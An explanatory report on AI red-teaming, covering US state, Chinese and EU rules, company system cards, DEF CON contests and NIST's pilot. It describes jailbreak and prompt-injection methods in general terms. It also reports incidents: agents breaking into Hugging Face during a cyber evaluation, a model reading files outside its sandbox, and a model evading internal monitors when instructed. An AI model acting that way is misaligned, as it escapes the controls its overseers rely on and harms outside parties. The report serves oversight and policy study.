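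Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities and whether its mitigations are adequate, and how it uses third parties to assess both. "Catastrophic" here means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used none complies by reporting that.

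These duties can indirectly make red-teaming compulsory, although they neither mention nor define it. If a company promises in its framework to conduct red-teaming before every release, the duty to "comply with" the framework makes that promise legally binding. The company can drop the promise, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers this far too weak. It argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that nothing in the law prevents a company from writing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. A large developer is unlikely to publish such a sentence, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the criticism seems to read the text accurately, since SB 53 sets no minimum amount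 of testing. The law also doesn't require an outsider to check the company's account. A draft described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* would have introduced annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't include them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation held up New York's RAISE Act as the better model. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), did come closer to a duty to test. Under it, developers had to:

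- describe in detail their procedure for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through misuse or modification;
- keep records of tests and results detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure;
- hold back any model whose deployment would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The governor negotiated a replacement for this version with legislators and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops all three duties and follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas a California framework must describe how the company "approaches" it. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from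 $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires red-teaming only by implication.

Illinois has gone further on outside checks with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page lists frameworks, transparency reports, third-party evaluations and audits, but not red-teaming. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

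From 2028, large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit covering compliance with the law and the company's internal controls. The auditor must know about frontier AI safety but, on this description, doesn't have to attack a model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the company then publishes a "high-level summary" of the audit report, and neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

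An audit of this kind could still make red-teaming claims more reliable, because an auditor can check whether promised tests took place, but it can't make up for a framework that promises few tests. There is also some doubt about who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist.

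The best argument for the states' approach is that legislators can't keep up with testing methods. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to keep attack techniques out of a statute but a weaker reason to leave out a duty to test, since Article 55 imposes that duty in a single clause without prescribing any technique.

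### China's pass marks

China, unlike the EU and the American states, has set numerical thresholds for an acceptable result. Regulations in force since August 2023 require a security assessment for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets out what a provider should check. A national standard with the same general approach, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally only a recommended standard, but regulators consult it when they decide whether to register a service.

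Under the 2024 document, the provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. The risks include violations of "core socialist values", such as threats to state power, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The provider also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and tests at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

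Testers would call this a benchmark, although each provider writes its own questions. Its advantages over an open-ended attack are that a company knows in advance what it has to achieve and an official can tell whether it did. The limit on unnecessary refusals is also a good idea, because a red team that looks only for harmful answers would find no fault with a model that refused everything.

The weakness of this standard is that an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model just meets it by answering 5% of the forbidden questions. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the true figure could be much higher. The medical models that Pan and colleagues tested did well on a fixed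 exam but mostly failed against an automated attacker.

An open-ended attack can find problems that nobody thought to include in a fixed test's question bank, but it has no natural pass mark, and two teams may report different findings on the same model. A regulator could sensibly ask for both, with a fixed test as the minimum and an open-ended attack in addition. The EU's Code comes close to this, except that each developer sets its own minimum.

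### Proposals in Washington and London

Two proposals in the US Congress would give the federal government a much larger role in testing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Neither was law in early December 2026. President Trump took care not to authorise pre-release approval in his June 2026 order, and either bill would ordinarily need his signature.

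In the UK, *Guardrails for growth*, a Commons committee report from November 2026, calls for statutory access to models and independent verification of safety claims. The government opposes mandatory testing. Its AI Security Institute already tests leading models by agreement with their developers. The argument against legislating goes back at least to the previous government's 2023 white paper, which warned that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. Voluntary testing has given the institute early access to several important models, but developers decide which models it sees and for how long. The committee's proposals are meant to address that limitation.

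### Do these laws reach the testing itself?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Soares, OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. The harm came from the kind of testing these laws are meant to encourage.

EU law may exempt such a case, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, how they test and contain their models. It added that some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the law. The Commission seems to disagree, or at least to think the point worth contesting. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported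 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Read literally, the Act supports the lawyers' argument only for models that were not yet on the market, and its other provisions weaken the argument even for those. Article 55(1)(b) includes "development" among the sources of systemic risk that a company must assess, and recital 114 calls for evaluation before first release. A duty to test before release makes little sense if the law does not cover anything that happens before release. One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as starting when a company releases a model but also covering how it developed and tested that model. The duties would then not apply to a model that never reached the market.

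Even if the Act applies, the Code contains little that addresses this kind of accident. It calls for sandboxes (closed environments for running a model) to keep the model from copying itself out, and for security during evaluations to protect the model from theft. It contains nothing as specific about protecting other people's computers from a model under test.

California took OpenAI to court on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports. The breach does not fit well under SB 53's incident rules. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test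 only if the test was designed to provoke it. An agent that deceived its developer during a hacking test might therefore count, but one that only broke into another company's system would not.

Giving outsiders access to a new model for testing also doesn't trigger the duty to publish a report on it. California and New York do not treat a model as deployed when a developer gives it to a third party mainly for evaluation, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has the same exclusion. This makes sense, because a company shouldn't have to announce a model before outsiders can test it. All three states do require a developer's framework to explain how it manages the risks of using models internally, though not to any set standard.

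New York's original law would have fitted the breach better. It treated a frontier model's autonomous "behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident if the behavior was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The replacement signed in March 2026, four months before the breach, dropped that wording.

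## How do AI companies present their red-teaming?

AI companies present red-teaming as a routine step before release and as evidence that the model is safe. They do this mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Because the law mostly leaves testing to the developer, outsiders often know little about an exercise beyond what the developer put in the card.

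Companies also use red-teaming in their publicity. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that OpenAI featured it prominently on the launch page for Sora, its video generator, and that Google made a short documentary about its own red team, which had over a million views by 2025. Companies also cite red-teaming when someone questions their safeguards. In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak and stressed the extensive red-teaming behind the release.

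### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI has used outside red teams for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs these exercises.

Company staff first list the areas to test, based on early results, the skills they expect the new model to have and past problems with content. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power, and those for DALL-E 3 included misleading images and bias. Staff then recruit outside testers with relevant expertise, who can add to the list.

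OpenAI also chooses which version of the model the testers get. An early version without safeguards is awkward to use, and the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing the released product shows most accurately what users will encounter, but users are already exposed to any problems the testers find.

Testers usually record each finding in a set format, with the prompt, the output, a category and a severity rating. Staff then check whether the output breaks a company policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

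Some findings have led to new or stronger safeguards. Testers of DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past its safeguards with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can converse aloud, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to build a safeguard and a test that detects when the model strays from its preset voices.

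OpenAI also turns findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones testers had written on selected subjects. A second program, also based on GPT-4, checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each forbidden request before drawing anything. The company can easily repeat such a test on every later version, but the test will mostly cover the kinds of failure that the first testers thought of.

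Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming is expensive, that its results go out of date as the model changes, and that testers need ever more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous. They add that testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Their most useful concession for a regulator is in the conclusion, where they write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". The developer is therefore not the only proper judge of an acceptable result, even in OpenAI's own account.

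None of the paper's examples ends with a delayed release, but testing did slow OpenAI's development work in 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. The model also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability already defined in its safety framework, and temporarily slowed development while it strengthened its protections. It released Astra on 3 September.

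### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic at first relied heavily on crowd workers for red-teaming. Gillespie and colleagues write that it recruited several hundred untrained workers for an early project and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The same workers both attacked the model and judged whether its answers were harmful.

By 2026 Anthropic's arrangements were more elaborate. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it still hires crowd workers for adversarial testing, runs most evaluations in-house, and also has external evaluators test different versions of the model. It engages those evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Only the Code generally requires outside testing, so it may be one reason Anthropic uses them.

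Google calls its AI red team "ethical hackers", a term from computer security. Microsoft encourages its testers to consult experts on particular kinds of harm. After red-teaming 100 generative AI products, its researchers argued that the work will always need people. OpenAI puts more trust in automation. Ahmad and colleagues expected automated attackers to take over some of the work, leaving people to concentrate on the most valuable areas. By 2026, OpenAI was using an automated red-teaming agent, GPT-Red, to train and test its models.

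Gillespie and colleagues observe that each company is developing its own version of red-teaming to suit its priorities and brand. So when two companies advertise "extensive red-teaming", one may mean a week of work by invited biologists and the other a program that runs all night.

### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but the September cards are close enough in date to compare fairly.

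Because Anthropic's card is more than 200 pages long, many readers will read only the summary. The table compares what the two companies disclose in their summaries, in Anthropic's introduction, and in OpenAI's account of its attack tests.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Mostly Anthropic itself, with external evaluators and crowd workers | Internal and external jailbreak testers, automated attackers, and the testing company Gray Swan |
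| For how long | No duration in the summary | No duration in the summary, but some results by number of attempts |
| With what access | Versions with training to refuse harmful requests, without it, or both | For jailbreak tests, the model without its production safeguards |
| What they found | No evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak; one case of the model reading files outside its test environment | More resistance than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to jailbreaks and hidden instructions |
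| What the company changed | Fewer false alarms from the safeguards than Fable 5 had at launch, but a wider safety margin on hacking than Opus 5 has | New training against jailbreaks, and stricter refusals for users it flags as high-risk |
| What the summary leaves out | How many people attacked the safeguards, and how many attempts they made | The same, and whether any known jailbreak still works |

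Anthropic's main claim about jailbreaks is that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, contains almost the same sentence. The claim is careful, but its strength depends on how hard the testers looked, which the summary does not state. It also does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and Anthropic itself decides which ones are critical. The disclosed facts support the modest conclusion that the company's testing did not find a complete failure of the safeguards.

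OpenAI goes further and claims that Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledges that those models were bound to do badly, because the prompts were chosen for having worked on them. A new model could score higher even if it had just as many weaknesses, provided they were different. Astra might also have learned to recognise the attackers used in its training. OpenAI partly guards against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

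A second test is more convincing because it is closer to what a patient attacker would do. The attackers changed tactics over several turns in response to Astra's answers, and OpenAI had again kept them out of Astra's training. For a budget of, say, ten attempts, the model passed only if it withheld dangerous help all ten times. Astra again did better than earlier models. Together, the tests support the claim that Astra resists these attackers better than its predecessors did, but they can't show how often someone would succeed against the actual product, because OpenAI switched off the product's additional safeguards for the tests. An attacker would presumably find it harder with those on.

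OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. That cuts the failure rate from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 476, but someone who planted 1,000 such attacks could still expect about two to work. OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra and GPT-Red's evaluations to test it, so some of the gain may come from training on attacks similar to those in the test. Testing by an outside company such as Gray Swan is a useful check on that.

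The companies also disclosed unfavorable results. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. An outside partner caught the model using a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 5.5, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI warned that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to. These admissions make the cards more credible than ordinary advertising, since a company gains little by inventing them.

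Some caveats were missing from OpenAI's card at launch. Six days later, the company added the important qualification that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

Both summaries are weakest in explaining how findings led to fixes. OpenAI gives one example in its public account of preparing Astra for release. Automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6's safeguards had found universal jailbreaks (tricks that work on many different requests), and the company improved its filters to catch more of them. OpenAI doesn't say in that passage how many jailbreaks it found or what share the filters now stop.

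### A fuller account from an outside tester

An outside organisation has shown that more detail is possible. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a biosecurity group gives the dates of its work on OpenAI's next model, which it tested for help with biological misuse:

- 26 October: SecureBio gets access.
- 30 October: it delivers preliminary findings.
- 6 November: OpenAI supplies updated versions that are candidates for launch.
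- 13 November: SecureBio delivers its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI releases the model.

SecureBio tested the same underlying model with different safeguards. One version had no biological safeguards, one lacked only the filters around the model, and others had full production safeguards. The most important finding was that, with only the filters removed, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers run on synthetic DNA orders. The model was supposed to refuse dangerous requests even without the filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every request on the task.

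Every version with production safeguards refused the task from start to finish, so a tester who had only the finished product would have missed the weakness. This is good evidence for giving outsiders deeper access. The case also shows that a company can repair a safeguard quickly when it learns of a problem before launch. But SecureBio had only 15 weekdays from first access to final report, five fewer than the minimum the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations, and only about a week with the launch candidates.

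Details of this kind also keep readers from overestimating a product's danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra and its successor on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment. A critic who quoted the results without that warning would make the product look more dangerous than the test showed.

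### What companies promise in advance

A system card describes what a company did for one model, while a safety framework sets out the company's standing rules for all its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies could score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider".

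Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Microsoft 18% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and low scores are perhaps natural for a young industry, but Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could reach 54% just by copying the best existing practice on each criterion.

The scores for red-teaming were far worse. No company scored more than 10% on open-ended red-teaming to identify new kinds of risk, or on using red-team findings to update its account of how harm could occur. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming might uncover new risks, but neither described a process for finding them. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on the role of internal audit as an independent check.

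These gaps matter because SB 53 holds large developers to the commitments in their frameworks. This evidence suggests companies that advertised red-teaming when they launched a model had committed to very little of it in those frameworks.

The study also found some broken promises. Six companies that had agreed in Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not done so by the time of the assessment. Elon Musk's xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. In cyber tests, Grok 4 exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained those thresholds.

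The scores warrant caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written in their frameworks, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. An AI Lab Watch assessment that they cite gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas they scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. The documents have also changed. Stelling and colleagues used Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and did not score the compliance framework that the company now cites when it describes its external evaluators.

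### The people who do the testing

Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, object that the public display of red-teaming leaves out whose values the tests reflect and who does the work. These omissions concern them more than the charge of "security theater" made by other critics.

Companies readily admit that their models will produce some harmful outputs, but seldom explain how they decide what counts as harmful or why their staff are the right people to decide. Gillespie and colleagues see a precedent in early social media platforms, whose own employees judged content partly by gut feeling and often underestimated the harm to women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. OpenAI's procedure is open to the same mistake. Its staff choose the first areas to test and then compare the findings with policies the company wrote, and outside testers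 can object but don't make the final decision.

Red-teaming work is also hard for outsiders to see. Employees have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from speaking publicly. Outside experts may receive prestige or free use of the model instead of money. Companies are also outsourcing work to contractors, often overseas, whose staff have less protection and little prospect of a career in the field.

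Some red-teaming may harm the people who do it. To test a model's safeguards, a red-teamer may have to think like a trafficker or a racist, plan what that person would ask for, and read the answer. Content moderators who spend their days with such material have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers also have to invent the abuse, which may cause "moral injury", distress at having violated one's own moral code. At DEF CON in 2023, organisers took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the on-call therapists. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help without asking for it.

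They present this as an essay, not an empirical study, and acknowledge that there is little research on red-teamers themselves, but they cite one study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological challenges. The comparison with moderation is convincing for red-teamers who read violent or sexual material all day, and much less so for those who look for flaws in browser code.

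Companies have written about the welfare of red-teamers. Ahmad and colleagues list psychological harm among the risks of red-teaming and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. In a paragraph on crowd workers in its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic promises to use only platforms that pay fairly and follow its wellness standards. But the paragraph omits pay rates, the platforms' names and the number of workers, so readers can't tell whether the policy protects anyone.

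Automation could spare people the worst material, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that it could also make the remaining testers even less visible and draw money away from their care.

### Reasons for saying less

Companies have a good reason not to publish everything their red-teaming finds. Ahmad and colleagues explain that revealing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. Delaying publication until the flaw is fixed is often not an option, since many such weaknesses have no known fix.

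The risk of teaching someone an attack explains only some of what companies leave out. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which versions it tested and when, what the tests covered, who the testers were, and selected examples that influenced a decision. Only the examples are likely to teach anyone an attack. SecureBio reported when it had access, what it tested and what OpenAI fixed, without publishing a usable prompt.

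Companies may also do more than they disclose. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 research, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because they could not tell from the company's framework whether the practice had continued. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep the frameworks vague. Some companies with low scores may therefore test their models thoroughly, and some with higher scores may not do what they promised. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

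## What have red-teaming exercises found?

Red-teaming exercises almost always find problems. The problems they find depend heavily on what the organisers ask for, how long the testers get and what earns points. Outsiders can seldom trace a finding to a decision about a product.

### Six early cases and 104 papers

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues collected public reports and news stories about six exercises. Developers ran five of them on their own models: Microsoft on Bing Chat, OpenAI on GPT-4, DeepMind on Gopher, and Anthropic on Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth was the 2023 contest at DEF CON. The models are long out of date, but the study remains a useful record of how companies handled what their red teams found.

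Testers found risky behaviour in all six cases, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. No one decided against releasing the model in any of these cases. Companies turned to fixes instead, though some were only ideas, and they often gave no details of the fixes if the model was already public. There was no standard for reporting whether a fix had worked, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the problem was gone.

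This doesn't show that red-teaming never stops a release. A company that shelves a model after bad tests has little reason to say so, so a search of public documents would tend to miss such cases. Still, Feffer and colleagues give a plausible reason such cases would be rare. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants the product out, while an external team might recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

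Companies published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Anthropic was the most open about its early crowd-worker project, releasing all 38,961 attacks so that others could use them to test their own models. It withheld the details of its national security testing of Claude 2 because it considered them too sensitive. Nobody published the full cost of an exercise, although this information would be of little use to attackers and would help outside groups judge whether they could afford to run one.

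Time limits varied widely. Crowd workers and contestants had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the developers described red-teaming lasting six or seven months before release. Short time limits push crowds towards easy attacks, so an exercise can produce thousands of successful attacks and still leave the harder areas completely untested. The number of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model has been tested.

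Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk studied. Sixty-nine covered only risks they call "dissentive", where people disagree about what counts as harmful, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with "consentive" risks, which nearly everyone would want to prevent, such as a model leaking private data or writing phishing emails. Another 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think researchers had put too much effort into the disputed harms, partly because guarding against these can make a model refuse harmless requests. They concede that there is no sharp line between the two kinds, but the distinction matters in practice for regulators because two red teams are much more likely to agree on whether a model leaked a password than on whether it was offensive.

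### DEF CON 2023: 21 set challenges

In a White House statement, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the DEF CON contest the first public assessment of its kind. Eight organisations supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Contestants had 50 minutes at a time to attempt any of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to invent a US law or to claim that it was a licensed therapist. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading.

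The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the totals:

- 2,244 people took part.
- They held 17,469 conversations with the models.
- They submitted 6,384 of these.
- The judges accepted 2,702.

The acceptance rate is 45% on the slides but 42% when calculated from the counts. Friedler, Singh and colleagues observed the event for the research institute Data & Society. Their paper, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, reports that about half of the submissions succeeded. It also reports more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge, which can't be right if the organisers' total is correct.

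Contestants submitted only the attempts they thought had worked, so these percentages don't measure how often the models failed. About 15% of all conversations ended in an accepted submission, but that figure also depends on what people chose to try. The challenge to extract a hidden credit card number attracted 2,350 conversations, while only 414 tested whether a model behaved worse in another language and 191 tested whether it treated majority and minority groups inconsistently.

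ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports the main result: contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules, but easy to make them say untrue things. The most successful approaches looked much like ordinary use, according to the organisers' later findings, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). A contestant who wrote with authority on a subject could get a model to agree with something false. A patient who is sure of a mistaken belief about a drug might unintentionally get a medical chatbot to agree with it. This is arguably the contest's most useful finding, since far more people talk to chatbots confidently than attack them.

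The exercise was less useful for deciding which company should fix which problem. The published data did not identify which company's model had produced each answer. Some companies also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra safeguards around the model. The organisers could therefore describe chatbots as a class but gave the public no way to compare companies' products.

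The set challenges also discouraged contestants from pursuing problems that nobody had thought of. Suppose a contestant noticed that a chatbot was encouraging a lonely user to stop seeing friends. No challenge covered this, so the judges would have had no criterion for accepting it, and pursuing it would have used up some of the 50 minutes without earning points. Contestants could find new ways to cause the 21 listed failures, and one challenge explicitly asked for unfamiliar techniques, but they had no reason to report a failure that wasn't on the list. Friedler and colleagues heard some participants question whether the event was red-teaming at all.

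Friedler and colleagues argue that red-teaming works better when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw. Tasks such as revealing a hidden card number gave the organisers this advantage, because judges can see whether the number is on the screen and can check thousands of such claims in a weekend.

### DEF CON 2024: find anything

The following year's organisers took the opposite approach, giving hackers one model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and a model card, a document stating what the model is for and how well it should perform. The card's claims were deliberately exaggerated. The task, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, was to find flaws that the card did not capture. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), an account by people who helped run and judge the event, reports that 495 participants produced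 200 flaw reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

Opening up the task produced little variety in the reports. The vast majority concerned the claim that the system would filter harmful content, and many contained only one prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The judges sent most submissions back at the first stage, often because they wanted evidence of a systematic failure, and one bad answer could be chance.

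To keep people interested, the judges then added $50 awards for interesting single prompts alongside the $500 awards for systematic flaws. This made things worse for a while, because contestants submitted large numbers of jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts at the start. The $50 awards helped to keep him going, though he was frustrated again when the judges stopped paying for jailbreaks. After several talks with them, he learned to build a proper case and left with $2,350. Training and feedback seem to have mattered as much as skill at attacking models, and a regulator that opened a reporting scheme to the public would presumably need to provide them.

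While reading the reports, the judges found a fault in their own set-up. A separate program was supposed to block harmful requests, but the version used at the event only prompted the model again with an instruction to refuse, which the model could ignore. Many of the reported failures reflected this fault. Testing OLMo by itself would not have revealed it, and anyone who blamed OLMo for the failures would have tried to fix the model instead of the blocking program.

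Open-ended testing also took far more work to judge. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 decisions to a small peer review. The judges included staff responsible for OLMo's safety, and the contest was about what its documentation should disclose, so a good report could lead directly to a change in the model card. Participants had more influence than those in 2023, though the developer's staff still helped decide which complaints were valid.

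### NIST's pilot

In autumn 2024, NIST piloted a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three ways: with a fixed list of prompts, with a red team, and with people using the applications normally. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, by Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), reports that the red-teaming was open to any adult living in the United States and that 457 people enrolled.

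The tasks were deliberately harmless. Red-teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They tried to make a meal planner suggest food the user was allergic to, and a travel planner invent places or give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Like China's standard, the pilot also penalised unnecessary refusals. NIST counted it as a failure if an application withheld information it was allowed to give.

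The full report from NIST (2025) includes example scores for three applications. They run up to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red team | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but within each row, the scores differ by method, and each method produced the worst score for a different application. The meal planner's worst result came from eight scripted questions about a Fourth of July barbecue. A regulator who had seen only its red-team score would have thought the application performed considerably better.

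Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. NIST combined the testers' ratings with the judgements of annotators who read the conversations. The television guide did badly in normal use largely because its users rated it poorly. By the annotators' judgements alone, the travel planner and the television guide did worst under red-teaming, while the meal planner still did worst on the fixed prompts. Three examples are too few for a general rule, but they count against treating red-teaming as the harshest test and skipping the others.

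The pilot also showed that failures can be hard to recognise, even on easy subjects. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, trained annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (15%). They will probably find subtler harms harder to judge than spoilers and recipes.

NIST's pilot tested the method more than it evaluated the seven applications, and the lessons NIST drew are mostly about measurement. It decided which questions measured which quality only after the testing, and in future it wants to decide this beforehand. It also plans to report how uncertain the scores are.

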